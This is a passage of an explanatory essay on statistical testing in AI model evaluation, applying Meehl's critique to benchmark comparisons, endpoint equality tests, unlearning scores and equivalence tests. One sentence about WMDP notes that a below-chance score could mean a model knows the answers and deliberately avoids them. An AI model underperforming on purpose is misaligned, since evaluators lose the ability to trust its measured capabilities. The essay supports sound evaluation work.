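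In 1967, Meehl conceded that his argument was less convincing here, but he still believed it, because almost anything an experimenter does to people will slightly affect their attention, arousal or motivation. He cited findings that people solve problems slightly worse in a messy room and think slightly better while squeezing a hand-grip. He was also confident that, if anyone tested enough people, those who were hungry would name colours at a different speed from those who had just eaten. By 1990 he had limited the argument to correlational research and to experiments that rely on differences the subjects bring with them. Lykken and several graduate students told him he was being too cautious. In *Theoretical false positive psychology*, Wilson, Harris and Wixted (2022) again raised the possibility that the null is never strictly true, because countless nuisance factors can introduce small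 effects.

The size of these nuisance effects relative to the standard error matters more than whether the null is ever exactly true. If true differences in the running example had a standard deviation of 0.1 points instead of 1, a false theory would pass only 7% of the time even with 50,000 questions. A randomized trial with a few hundred participants has a large standard error, so unless nuisance effects are sizeable, its false positive rate will be close to the stated 5%, and Meehl's argument gives little reason to distrust its result.

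### When the opposite result is a real possibility

The ratio of 2 comes from assuming that, without the theory, a gain and a loss are equally likely. A commenter on Gelman's post argued that a directional test can be strong if people have good reason to expect the opposite result. If informed people would otherwise give the predicted direction only a 10% chance, a success could favour the theory by a factor of up to 10. In METR's first trial of AI coding tools, every group of forecasters expected a speed-up, but the trial found a slowdown. A theory that had predicted the slowdown would have gained considerable support.

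The reader also pointed out that more data make it easier to catch a theory that predicts the wrong direction. In the running example, 37% of false theories pass on 50,000 questions, but the share with a significant result in the opposite direction is also 37%, up from 7% on 500 questions.

However, the predicted direction is often likely even if the theory is wrong. Meehl noted that researchers choose a direction with the help of common sense, which his colleague Leon Festinger called the "bubba factor". A psychologist with a worthless theory about two ability tests will still predict that they correlate positively, because ability tests nearly always do. Similarly, if nine in ten new AI models beat their predecessors on a benchmark, correctly predicting a gain can increase support for a theory by a factor of at most 1.1.

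### Objections to the urns, and ways to demand more of a theory

Keuth also objected to the urn model, arguing that if the urns hold infinitely many counters, the probability of drawing any particular theory is zero or undefined. Swoyer and Monson replied that Meehl needed only a long-run frequency, in which half the theories succeed over many random pairings. In 1990, Meehl added that a collection of all possible theories and experiments is no vaguer than the collection of possible experiments behind any 5% error rate, so a psychologist who rejects the urns as too vague would also have to give up significance tests.

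Other psychologists accepted the arithmetic and looked for stronger tests. Lykken (1968) wrote in *Statistical Significance in Psychological Research* that confirming a single directional prediction should usually add little confidence in a theory, and recommended testing several of its predictions. In *Nudging aside Meehl's paradox*, Leventhal (1994) blamed the weak evidence on directional predictions rather than on significance tests. He argued that a typical study is complex enough to test several predictions, and that a theory gains reasonable support if most or all of them succeed.

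A worthless theory with an even chance of getting each direction right will get five independent predictions right only once in 32 attempts. Swoyer and Monson suggested predicting the order of several group averages, and a random guess at the order of four groups is right once in 24 attempts. But predictions about similar benchmarks may not be independent. A model that happens to come out of training slightly better will probably lead on several mathematics benchmarks at once, so five wins on them may be hardly more convincing than one. The chess theory would face a harder test if it also predicted where the new model would show no gain, such as on history questions.

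In *Rationality in Psychological Research* (1985), Serlin and Lapsley proposed a "good-enough principle" to resolve the paradox. They also clarified that Meehl objected to what researchers infer about a theory from a test, not to the test itself. Predicting only a direction rules out about half of the possible results, so passing is weak evidence for the theory even if researchers know the true difference exactly.

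### Can two AI models be exactly equal?

Two models that disagree on 100 of 500 benchmark questions, and are equally likely to win each disagreement, will tie about 8% of the time. But the null hypothesis is about their accuracy on the whole population of similar questions. If they disagree on 20% of that population, their accuracies are equal only if each wins exactly half of those disagreements, and nothing in training ensures that.

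Two models with different weights can have the same accuracy. Reordering the units inside a neural network changes the list of weights without changing any of its answers. Two models may also both answer every question correctly on an easy benchmark, or differ so slightly that no answer changes. These cases are easy to recognise because both models get exactly the same questions right. Singh's comparisons showed that even compressed models usually differ more than this from their originals. Meehl's claim that the difference is almost never exactly zero is a safe assumption for most pairs of models that an evaluator would want to compare.

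Comparing two models also has something in common with his surveys, because pairing does not control for the many differences in how the two models were trained, such as the data, its order and the random starting weights. Differences like those Wang found between models trained with different random seeds are the crud factor of model comparisons. A developer could estimate their size by training several copies of the baseline with different seeds and measuring how much the scores vary, although this would be very expensive for the largest models.

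### A gain of 0.3 points on 50,000 questions

With the running example's disagreement rate of 20%, a gain of 0.3 points on 50,000 questions is not quite significant. The standard error is 0.2 points, so the one-sided p-value is 0.067, and the gain would have to be at least 0.33 points to pass. Closely related models disagree on fewer questions, which makes smaller gains detectable. Suppose the developer makes the chess model by training the baseline further on chess games, and the two models disagree on only 12% of the questions. The standard error is then √(0.12/50,000), or 0.155 points, and the same 0.3-point gain is significant, with a p-value of 0.026.

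The two models disagree on 6,000 questions, of which the new model gets 3,075 right and the baseline 2,925. The 90% interval for the gain runs from 0.05 to 0.55 points. This is reasonable evidence that the new model is slightly more accurate on questions of this kind, and a company could sensibly pick the new model if the two were otherwise identical. The interval also shows that the gain is very unlikely to be as large as 1 point.

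The same result is only weak evidence that chess improves mathematical reasoning. Further training on almost any text might move the score a little. If such changes had a standard deviation of 0.3 points and were as likely to be losses as gains, the new model would pass this test more than one time in five even if the theory were false. It could also lead by 150 questions merely because it states its final answer more clearly, so that the marking program misreads it less often.

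Swoyer and Monson gave a similar example in which one group receives a stimulant and another a placebo, but a different experimenter runs each group. One experimenter's garish tie might make people anxious, but only slightly, so the tie could explain a small difference between the groups but not a large one. For the same reason, a 5-point gain would be much better evidence for the chess theory than a 0.3-point gain, even if both were significant.

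Adding more mathematics questions would not rule out these other explanations, because it would make a real but irrelevant difference easier to detect. The developer would learn more by training several more copies of the baseline on the same amount of other text and checking whether the chess models consistently beat them. The developer could also use a minimum-effect test, which the new model would pass only if its gain were clearly larger than a margin chosen beforehand.

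## Testing a model against an exact predicted value

In a point-prediction test, the null hypothesis is the exact value predicted by the claim being tested. Meehl thought that physicists usually test their theories this way. They check whether the measured average differs from the theory's predicted value, in either direction, by more than the measurement error. Better instruments or more observations shrink that error, so the average must be closer to the prediction for the theory to pass. With perfect measurement, any difference would refute the theory. By contrast, in the directional tests that Meehl criticised, a larger sample makes a worthless theory more likely to pass.

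Meehl added that passing a point-prediction test never proves a theory, because other theories could imply the same result. If the predicted result does not occur, however, something in the theory or its supporting assumptions must be false.

### The chance of surviving by luck

Suppose the chess theory from the running example predicts a gain of exactly 6 points. The prediction passes the test if the estimated gain is within 1.96 standard errors of 6, which with 500 questions is between 2.1 and 9.9 points. A correct prediction passes 95% of the time, whatever the sample size.

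Now suppose the theory is false, and the true gain is equally likely to lie anywhere from −4 to 16 points, a 20-point range. The chance that the estimate lands close enough to 6 is then roughly the width of the surviving band divided by the width of the range:

2 × 1.96 × SE/20.

| Questions | Estimates that survive | False prediction survives | True prediction survives | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
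| 500 | 2.1 to 9.9 points | 39% | 95% | 2.4 |
| 2,000 | 4.0 to 8.0 points | 20% | 95% | 4.8 |
| 50,000 | 5.6 to 6.4 points | 4% | 95% | 24 |

A reader who gave the theory a 20% chance of being true would raise that to 38% if it passed a test with 500 questions, and to 86% if it passed one with 50,000. In the earlier example, the ratio for a theory that predicted only a gain could never exceed 2, even with unlimited data.

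Few predictions are exact. In a comment on *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and*, a reader noted that physical theories often depend on constants physicists must estimate, so they predict narrow intervals rather than exact values. This limits how hard the test can get. If the predicted 6 points came from a trend with its own standard error of 0.5 points, the evaluator would have to widen the band to allow for it. A false prediction would then pass the test 11% of the time on 50,000 questions, and about 10% of the time even with unlimited data.

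### Gelman's advice to social scientists

In the same post, from January 2026, Gelman describes astronomy as a series of useful rejections. Astronomers replaced Copernicus's circular orbits with Kepler's ellipses, added planets when the ellipses did not fit, and eventually needed general relativity. At each step, they rejected the model they had been using, so they learned something from its failure. A psychologist learns much less from rejecting a difference of zero that nobody believed in.

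Gelman advises psychologists against making exact predictions. He considers the strong models social scientists already have, such as prospect theory in the study of decisions, gross oversimplifications that nobody expects to fit reality. He would rather they build the best model they can, use it until they find where it fails to fit the data, and then improve it. When a reader asked why psychologists should not test strong models, he replied that too many things are going on in a person's head.

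The same advice makes sense for the chess theory. If the developer predicted a gain of 6 points and measured 5.4 on 50,000 questions, the test would reject the prediction. But the theory came within 0.6 points when the gain could have been anything from −4 to 16, so the developer should probably try to correct it before abandoning it.

### Exact claims about AI models

Most of evaluators' exact predictions come from claims that two things are the same, because evaluators rarely have a theory that predicts a benchmark gain to a fraction of a point. A company may claim to serve the model that a developer published, or an engineer may claim that a faster way of running a model leaves its outputs unchanged. Both claims predict a difference of zero. Unlike a zero difference between two separately trained models, this one could be exactly true, because the same weights and procedure give the same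 distribution of outputs.

Random guessing also gives an exact predicted score. WMDP is a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, each with four options. A model that guesses at random should score 25%, with a standard error of 0.7 points, so a score between 23.6% and 26.4% is consistent with guessing. A score well below 25% could mean that the model recognizes the right answers and avoids them.

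But a model with no knowledge of the answers might always choose the first option instead of guessing at random. If that option were correct on 27% of the questions, the model would score 27% and fail the test.

Researchers run into a similar problem with membership inference attacks, which use a model's confidence to guess whether it saw particular texts in training. They measure an attack's success by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen training text above a randomly chosen unseen one. For a model that never saw any of the texts, the AUC should be 0.5. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) explain in *OpenUnlearning* that this holds only if the two sets of texts are otherwise alike, which is hard to arrange. Some benchmarks therefore replace 0.5 with the AUC of a model known not to have seen the texts.

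Researchers can always blame a failed prediction on an assumption of this kind, and Meehl complained that psychologists did so too freely. An evaluator can guard against this by checking the assumptions before testing the prediction, for example by counting how often each option is correct.

### Does an endpoint serve the published model?

Many developers use AI models through an endpoint, a service that runs the model on a company's computers and returns its answers. The company may quantize the model (store its weights at lower precision) to save money, and customers cannot see whether it has. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats checking for such a change as a point-prediction test. The null hypothesis is that, for a given set of prompts, the endpoint's answers come from exactly the same probability distribution as answers from the published weights.

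The evaluator collects one sample of answers from each source and compares answers to the same prompt, counting the positions at which two answers have the same character. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is

average similarity within the reference sample + average similarity within the endpoint sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples.

If the two distributions are the same, the statistic is zero apart from sampling error. Suppose that pairs of answers match at 20% of positions within the reference sample, 26% within the endpoint sample and 20% between the two. The statistic is then 0.20 + 0.26 − 2 × 0.20 = 0.06. To get a p-value, the evaluator repeatedly draws both samples from the published model and counts how often the statistic is at least that large.

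In simulations with about 250 answers from each source, ten per prompt, the test had a median power of 77% against changes such as quantization and watermarking (adding a hidden statistical pattern to the text). Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints that nine companies offered for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They used 200 to 250 answers per test and a 1% significance level, repeated each test ten times, and counted an endpoint as failing if at least half of the repeats rejected the null. Eleven of the 31 failed. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, while those of Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed every one. Liang, a co-author, is a co-founder of Together AI, a conflict of interest the authors disclosed.

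The eleven failures are good evidence that those endpoints served something different, since false positives at the 1% level would be rare. The passes are weaker evidence that the other endpoints did not. Together AI had disclosed that it quantized models, so if it did so on the endpoints tested, the test missed a real change. The test also compares characters position by position, and two different distributions can be identical on that measure.

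*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to give access to well-known models. One provider's versions of GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed detectably from the official ones on two benchmarks of mathematics and science questions. According to the paper, passing the test should not be taken as proof that a service provides the official model, because the test covers only the samples evaluated.

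### Harmless differences in a large sample

Developers commonly run models at either full or half precision (fp32 or fp16), and few customers would object to either. But the two produce slightly different distributions, so a test against the full-precision model would reject an endpoint serving the right model at half precision if the sample were large enough. Gao and colleagues avoided this by widening the null hypothesis to include both versions. They compared each endpoint with both and failed it only if it differed significantly from each. This reduced the test's power somewhat.

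The test can also detect other small changes. Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model on 1,000 examples of computer code. After one pass through the examples, the test detected the change more than half the time from the model's continuations of Wikipedia passages, which had nothing to do with code.

A rejection should therefore come with an estimate of the size of the difference. For Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B, the discrepancy was 0.03, which is hard to attribute to harmless rounding because it is about the same as the discrepancy between the published Llama-3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. But the measure is only a rough guide to quality. Across pairs of endpoints and models on a programming benchmark, it explained about 39% of the variation in how far their accuracies differed.

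Widening the null hypothesis works when the evaluator can list the acceptable versions in advance. If there are too many to list, the evaluator needs a margin for the size of the difference instead.

### TOFU's forgetting score

With too little data, by contrast, a test can fail to reject even a badly wrong prediction. This matters most when a high p-value counts as success, as in a widely used benchmark for unlearning. Unlearning methods modify a trained model to remove the influence of some of its training data, for example when someone asks a company to delete their personal information.

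In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) invented 200 authors, wrote 20 questions and answers about each with the help of GPT-4, and trained models on all 4,000. An unlearning method then has to remove what a model learned about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. The resulting model is compared with a "retain model", which was never trained on those authors. If unlearning has worked perfectly, the two models should respond to questions about the forgotten authors in the same way.

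For each of these questions, Maini and colleagues calculate a "truth ratio", the average probability that a model gives to several wrong answers divided by the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the right one. They compare the two models' truth ratios with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For any value of the truth ratio, each model has some proportion of questions that fall below it, and the test statistic, D, is the largest difference between the two models' proportions. They call the test's p-value the "forget quality" and treat a high value as strong forgetting.

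From the formula they give for the test, the p-value for n questions is approximately

p = 2e^(−nD²),

up to a maximum of 1. The same gap between the models therefore produces a much better score on a smaller set of questions:

| Authors to forget | Questions | Largest gap that passes at the 5% level | p-value for a gap of 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 0.30 | 1 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.10 | 0.006 |

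With 40 questions, an unlearned model can pass even if the proportion of its answers at or below some truth ratio differs from the retain model's by almost 30 percentage points. Still, none of the four simple methods that Maini and colleagues tried could pass on the 40-question set, because the resulting models differed from the retain model by more than that.

Results from *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) show how much the number of questions can affect forget quality. The paper compares eleven unlearning methods, averaging each method's forget quality over five trials. Eight scored above 0.05 when forgetting 10 authors, but only five did when forgetting 20. Some of this decline is real, because forgetting more authors is harder. But the formula also implies that doubling the number of questions turns a p-value of p into p²/2, even if the gap stays the same. ULD's score fell from 0.169 to 0.012,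 and the larger sample alone would have reduced it to about 0.014. RMU's score fell from 0.532 to 0.001, but the larger sample would explain a fall only to 0.14. These calculations are rough because they use averages of p-values, but they suggest that ULD forgot 20 authors about as well as it forgot 10.

Using non-rejection as the goal also reverses the effect of lowering the significance level, which makes the claim easier to support instead of demanding stronger evidence for it. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) counts a p-value of 0.05 or more as good forgetting, and notes that some applications prefer a smaller threshold such as 0.01. On 200 questions, using 0.01 would raise the largest passing gap from 0.14 to 0.16. *SOUL* (2024) also reports a "forget quality" from the same test, but it compares the forget set with the retain set and subtracts the p-value from 1, so its scores are not comparable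 with TOFU's.

### Criticism of the score, and its replacements

A model that produces gibberish can get a high forget quality because it gives similarly low probabilities to right and wrong answers. Maini and colleagues therefore report a separate score for how useful the model remains. In the *Temper-Then-Tilt* comparison, the RMU models that scored 0.532 for forgetting had a utility of zero.

*Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (Cho, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) shows that forget quality can improve greatly with little or no forgetting, a problem that testing on more questions would not solve. A simple unlearning method raised a Llama model's forget quality from about 10⁻²¹ to 10⁻⁵, but the model could still reproduce, word for word, answers it was meant to forget. The score was far worse when calculated with the original answers instead of paraphrases. The test still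 correctly failed the model, since a p-value of 10⁻⁵ is far below the usual threshold.

Cho and colleagues propose a distance called FADE as a replacement. They sample answers from the unlearned model and the retain model, then measure how much more probable each answer is under the model that produced it than under the other. Identical models score zero. Collecting more answers makes the estimate more precise without systematically raising or lowering it, which is a clear advantage over a p-value. They also measure the distance that randomness in training produces, to indicate how close to the retain model an unlearned model can reasonably be expected to get. Measured by FADE, many unlearning methods left the model further from the retain model than it had been before unlearning.

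Dorna and colleagues, who include three of TOFU's creators, instead trained 30 models with the knowledge to be forgotten and 30 without it, then checked how well 12 measures could distinguish the two groups. Forget quality was not among the 12, but the truth ratio it is based on separated the groups best, with an AUC of 0.95. Extraction strength, which measures how little of an answer a model must be given to complete the rest, did best overall when they also considered how reliable each measure remained after they compressed or retrained the models.

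Researchers have not agreed on a replacement for the p-value as a forgetting score. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) still uses it, while *UnlearningSoup* (2026) combines four of the measures that Dorna and colleagues evaluated.

### Evidence in favour of an exact value

A p-value can be evidence against a point null but never for it, so a large p-value may mean either that the prediction is correct or that the sample is too small to refute a wrong one. Bayesian statisticians can distinguish these cases with a Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. Unlike a p-value, a Bayes factor requires the evaluator to specify what to expect if the prediction is false.

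In the running example, the prediction is a gain of 6 points, and the alternative is that the gain is equally likely to be anywhere from −4 to 16. If the estimate is exactly 6, the Bayes factor favours the prediction by 4 to 1 with 500 questions, 8 to 1 with 2,000 and 40 to 1 with 50,000. With only 20 questions, an estimate of 5 points would favour it by 1.2 to 1, which is almost no evidence. The significance test would not reject the prediction in any of these four cases.

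The two methods can also contradict each other. Suppose the estimate is always 2.5 standard errors above the prediction:

| Questions | Estimate | Two-sided p-value | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 11.0 points | 1.2% | 5.7 to 1 against the prediction |
| 2,000 | 8.5 points | 1.2% | 2.9 to 1 against |
| 50,000 | 6.5 points | 1.2% | 1.8 to 1 in favour |
| 1,000,000 | 6.1 points | 1.2% | 7.8 to 1 in favour |

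The significance test rejects the prediction every time, but with 50,000 questions or more the Bayes factor supports it. This is the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. An estimate of 6.1 with a tiny standard error would be surprising if the true gain were exactly 6, but it would be even more surprising under the alternative, which spreads its probability over 20 points and so puts very little near 6.1. For a fixed p-value, the support for the prediction grows with the square root of the sample size.

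Both calculations are correct. The significance test checks the data against the prediction alone, while the Bayes factor compares how well the prediction and one particular alternative fit the data. The Bayes factor is most useful when the exact value is a serious possibility, such as when a company may be serving the published weights. Two separately trained models are very unlikely to have exactly equal accuracies, so a Bayes factor in favour of zero difference shows only that zero fits better than the alternative.

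The Bayes factor also depends heavily on the alternative. If the evaluator had expected a false prediction to miss by at most 1 point, giving a range of 5 to 7, the Bayes factor for the estimate of 6.5 on 50,000 questions would be 5.7 to 1 against the prediction instead of 1.8 to 1 in favour. An evaluator who reports a Bayes factor should therefore fix the range before seeing the data and show how the Bayes factor changes with other reasonable ranges. The 95% interval, which does not depend on the range, runs from 6.1 to 6.9 points, so the prediction of 6 is probably slightly too low, but by less than 1 point.

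## Testing whether a difference is small enough to ignore

Evaluators often want to show that two models are about equally good. For example, a company that has compressed a model to make it cheaper to run may want to tell customers that it still works as well as the original. A common mistake is to test the null hypothesis of zero difference, get a p-value above 5%, and report that the models perform the same.

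A non-significant difference may mean only that there were too few questions, as with TOFU's forgetting score. At the running example's disagreement rate, a model that is truly 4 points worse than its baseline has a 48% chance of showing no significant difference on 500 questions, and an 85% chance on 100. An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the difference is too large to ignore, and the evaluator needs enough data to reject it.

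### The margin and the two tests

No test can show that a difference is exactly zero. To do so, an evaluator would have to reject the null hypothesis that the difference is anything other than zero. That hypothesis includes differences as small as a millionth of a point, which no benchmark could distinguish from zero. Serlin and Lapsley, citing a 1976 textbook by Bradley, pointed out that a test limited to 5% false positives would therefore detect a true difference of zero only 5% of the time.

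The statisticians Hodges and Lehmann had suggested a way round this in 1954. According to *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, they proposed testing whether two averages differ by more than "the smallest difference of practical interest". This amount is the margin, which the evaluator chooses before seeing the data, according to what the model is for. Suppose that here it is 2 points. The test then has four steps:

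1. State the null hypothesis that the true difference is at least 2 points, in either direction.
2. Split it into two directional nulls: the new model is worse by 2 points or more, and the new model is better by 2 points or more.
3. Test each one at the 5% level. If d is the observed difference in points and SE its standard error, the data reject a loss of 2 points or more when (d + 2)/SE is above 1.645, and a gain of 2 points or more when (2 − d)/SE is above 1.645.
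4. Conclude that the models are equivalent only if the data reject both nulls. The p-value of the whole test is the larger of the two p-values.

This procedure is TOST. The table shows its results when the new model is ahead by 0.5 points.

| Questions | p-value against a loss of 2 points | p-value against a gain of 2 points | 90% interval | p-value against zero difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
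| 500 | 0.11 | 0.23 | −2.8 to 3.8 | 0.80 | Inconclusive |
| 2,000 | 0.006 | 0.07 | −1.1 to 2.1 | 0.62 | Inconclusive |
| 50,000 | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.01 | Equivalent, but not identical |

With 2,000 questions, the evaluator can rule out a loss of 2 points but not quite a gain of 2, so the p-value of the whole equivalence test is 0.07. With 50,000 questions, the evaluator can conclude that the new model is better, but by less than 2 points.

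An evaluator can reach the same conclusions from the 90% confidence interval, which extends 1.645 standard errors either side of the estimate. The evaluator can reject a loss of 2 points when the interval's lower end is above −2, and a gain of 2 points when its upper end is below 2. The evaluator can therefore declare the models equivalent at the 5% level exactly when the whole interval lies between −2 and 2.

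### Why each test can use the full 5%

An evaluator who runs two tests usually has to make each one stricter, as in a two-sided test, where each direction gets only 2.5%.

In TOST, the evaluator claims equivalence only if both tests reject their nulls. Suppose the new model is truly 2 points better, so a claim of equivalence would be false. The test against a gain of 2 points wrongly rejects its null 5% of the time. The other test will probably, and correctly, reject a loss of 2 points, but requiring both rejections can only make a false claim rarer. The same reasoning applies if the new model is truly 2 points worse. The true difference cannot be at both ends of the margin at once, so the two 5% error rates do not add up to 10%.

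Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. Berger and Hsu used the idea to simplify and unify the theory of equivalence testing in *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets* (1996). An evaluator who insists on a 95% interval runs each test at 2.5%, which is legitimate but stricter than the 5% level and requires more questions.

### Four possible results

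The test of zero difference and the equivalence test answer separate questions, so an evaluator can report both. There are four possible combinations:

| | 90% interval inside the margin | 90% interval extends beyond the margin |
|---|---|---|
| **Significantly different from zero** | There is a difference, but it is too small to matter | There is a difference, and it may be large enough to matter |
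| **Not significantly different from zero** | Any difference is too small to matter | Inconclusive |

An evaluator who tests only for zero difference would describe both results in the bottom row as "no significant difference", even though one supports a claim of equivalence and the other is inconclusive. The report should also give the margin, since "equivalent to within 2 points" is a much stronger claim than "equivalent to within 10 points".

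A dispute in psychology shows how researchers can miss this distinction. In 1975 the psychologist Anthony Greenwald advised researchers to decide, before collecting data, how large an effect must be to count as more than trivial. In 2009 he and others published a study of 1,411 people's voting intentions in the 2008 US presidential election. They reported that tests of automatic racial attitudes helped predict the vote, but they set no such threshold.

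Replication Index's *Failure to Accept the Null-Hypothesis* reanalysed the published correlations for the race IAT, the best known of these tests. After adjusting for political views and openly stated racial attitudes, it estimated the test's contribution at 0.000 on a standardized scale, with a 95% interval from −0.047 to 0.046. The whole interval is well inside the suggested margin of 0.1. The blog chose that margin long after the study, but any margin above 0.05 would lead to the same conclusion.

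The post also combined the results of many studies of the same test, which gave an estimated effect of 0.084, with an interval from 0.040 to 0.121. This effect is significantly different from zero but may be larger than 0.1. The voting study therefore belongs in the bottom left of the table and the combined estimate in the top right.

### How many questions an equivalence test needs

An evaluator with 500 questions cannot show equivalence within a margin of 2 points, whatever the result. Even if the two models tied, the 90% interval would run from −3.3 to 3.3 points. The interval can fit inside the margin only when the standard error is below 2/1.645, or about 1.2 points, which takes at least 1,350 questions.

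For a reasonable chance of success, the standard error has to be smaller still. Suppose that the true difference is zero. The estimate has to land within 2 − 1.645 × SE of zero, and a normally distributed estimate lands within 1.28 standard errors of its true value 80% of the time. For 80% power, therefore,

2 = (1.645 + 1.28) × SE,

so the standard error must be 0.68 points. Since SE = √(0.20/n), this takes about 4,300 questions. With 2,000 questions, the power is only 28%. Halving the margin to 1 point would quadruple the requirement, to about 17,000.

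Assuming a true difference of zero is optimistic for two separately trained models. If there is a real difference inside the margin, the estimate has less room before the interval crosses the nearer end:

| True difference | Questions for 80% power, 2-point margin |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 4,300 |
| 0.5 points | 5,600 |
| 1 point | 12,400 |
| 1.5 points | 49,500 |

An evaluator who plans for zero difference when the true difference is 1 point will probably get an inconclusive result. Pairing makes these numbers smaller for compressed models because they disagree less with their originals. At a disagreement rate of 5%, each figure in the table would be a quarter as large.

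### Non-inferiority and minimum-effect tests

The company with the compressed model would not mind if the model turned out to be better than the original, so it needs only the half of TOST that tests for a loss. This is a non-inferiority test, and its null hypothesis is that the compressed model is worse than the original by 2 points or more.

With an observed gain of 0.5 points on 2,000 questions, the p-value is 0.006, so the evaluator can conclude that the new model is not worse by 2 points or more, even though the equivalence test on the same data was inconclusive. If the true difference is zero, 80% power requires 2 = (1.645 + 0.84) × SE, or about 3,100 questions, compared with 4,300 for the equivalence test. Fewer questions are needed because this test only has to rule out a loss of 2 points or more, while the equivalence test also has to rule out a gain that large.

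An evaluator who wants to show that a gain is large enough to matter can use a minimum-effect test, in which the null hypothesis is that the difference is at most the margin. With a margin of 2 points, the evaluator checks whether (d − 2)/SE is above 1.645. The running example's original gain of 4 points on 500 questions was just significant in a test against zero. Tested against a gain of 2 points, its p-value is 0.16, so the evaluator has not shown that the gain is large enough. The same gain on 2,000 questions would have a p-value of 0.02 and would pass.

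A minimum-effect test takes more data than a test against zero because the true difference is closer to the null hypothesis. If the new model is truly 3 points better, a one-sided test against zero needs about 1,375 questions for 80% power, but a test against a gain of 2 points needs about 12,400.

All of these are ordinary one-sided tests with the null hypothesis moved from zero to one end of the margin. For a gain, the null values are:

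| Test | Null hypothesis, with a 2-point margin |
|---|---|
| One-sided test | The gain is 0 or less |
| Non-inferiority test | The gain is −2 or less |
| Minimum-effect test | The gain is 2 or less |
| Equivalence test | The gain is −2 or less, or 2 or more |

### As the sample grows without limit

As the number of questions grows without limit, the standard error approaches zero, and each test either always or never rejects its null hypothesis unless the true difference lies exactly on the edge of that hypothesis. The table shows how often each test would reject its null in this limit, for four true gains and a margin of 2 points.

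| Test, and what it concludes on rejection | Gain of 0 | Gain of 1 (inside the margin) | Gain of 2 (at the margin) | Gain of 4 (beyond the margin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided test: the models differ | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One-sided test: the new model is better | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Equivalence test: the difference is below 2 points | 100% | 100% | 5% | 0% |
| Non-inferiority test: the new model is not worse by 2 points or more | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
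| Minimum-effect test: the gain is above 2 points | 0% | 0% | 5% | 100% |

If the new model were worse instead, the one-sided and minimum-effect tests would never reject their null hypotheses. The non-inferiority test would always pass a loss of 1 point, pass a loss of exactly 2 points 5% of the time, and never pass a loss of 4 points.

With enough data, the two tests against zero give the same result for a gain of 1 point as for a gain of 4, so they cannot separate trivial gains from important ones. An evaluator can separate them by running both an equivalence test and a minimum-effect test. With enough questions, one of these tests will reject its null unless the true gain is exactly 2 points. In that case both nulls are true, and about 90% of evaluations will be inconclusive no matter how many questions they use.

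A true gain of exactly 2 points is as unlikely as one of exactly zero, but a gain close to 2 points is more likely. An evaluator would need more than 1.2 million questions to have 80% power to show that a true gain of 1.9 points is below 2.

### What a margin changes in Meehl's argument

Under their good-enough principle, Serlin and Lapsley asked researchers to put a "good-enough belt" around the value they test and set its width in advance. They acknowledged that the statistics were not new and credited Hodges and Lehmann, among others.

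Meehl's complaint that the null hypothesis is always false doesn't apply to a test with a margin. Two separately trained models are almost never exactly equal, but they can easily be within 2 points of each other, so the result isn't known in advance, even with unlimited data. The chess model's gain of 0.3 points could pass a one-sided test on 50,000 questions, but it would fail a minimum-effect test with a 2-point margin, and more data would make the failure clearer.

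Meehl also complained that a worthless theory has an even chance of passing a directional test. Serlin and Lapsley replied that real theories are never worthless and that researchers deduce the direction from the theory instead of choosing it at random. This reply is weak, because Meehl had used the case only to find a lower limit on the chance of passing. Their better reply is that even if the direction is random, a theory can no longer pass when the true difference is inside the belt.

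The running example shows how much this helps. It again assumes that if the chess theory is false, the true differences are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1 point, and that if it is true, the gain is 4 points. The last column divides a true theory's chance of passing the minimum-effect test by a false theory's chance.

| Questions | False theory passes one-sided test | False theory passes minimum-effect test | True theory passes minimum-effect test | Ratio |
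|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 7% | 0.9% | 26% | 29 |
| 2,000 | 12% | 0.5% | 64% | 128 |
| 50,000 | 37% | 1.1% | 100% | 89 |
| Unlimited | 50% | 2.3% | 100% | 44 |

With unlimited data, a false theory passes only if its incidental difference is a gain of more than 2 points, which happens 2.3% of the time instead of 50%. But the rate is this low only because the margin is large compared with the incidental differences. If those differences had a standard deviation of 3 points, a quarter of false theories would pass.

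The table also assumes that the theory predicts a large gain. If it predicts only some gain, whose size follows the positive half of the same normal curve, a true theory will pass 4.6% of the time with unlimited data. That is twice as often as a false theory, the same ratio as without a margin. A minimum-effect test can strongly support a theory only if the theory predicts a gain larger than the margin. Serlin and Lapsley likewise required researchers to predict how much scores will rise as well as the direction.

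Nor does a margin reveal what caused a gain, so other explanations, such as marking errors, remain possible.

In randomized experiments, incidental differences are often small enough to fall within a modest margin. *Asking Statistical Questions*, another chapter of the same textbook, cites several large replications of well-known psychology experiments. One tested whether people answer more general-knowledge questions correctly after thinking about professors than about football hooligans. Among 4,493 participants, the difference was 0.14%, with an interval from −0.71% to 1.00%. The true effect may not be exactly zero, but the data are strong evidence against an effect of 2% or more.

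### A margin around an exact prediction

Serlin and Lapsley argued that physicists need a belt (a range of tolerance around a predicted value) as much as psychologists do. No theory is exactly right, so with perfect measurement an exact prediction would always fail. A physicist should therefore predict 2 plus or minus some tolerance rather than exactly 2.

For example, a measured gain of 5.4 points on 50,000 questions refuted the chess theory's exact prediction of 6. If the developer had instead predicted a gain within 1 point of 6, an equivalence test would check whether the data rule out both a gain of 5 points or less and a gain of 7 points or more. The larger of the two p-values would be 0.02, so the prediction would succeed.

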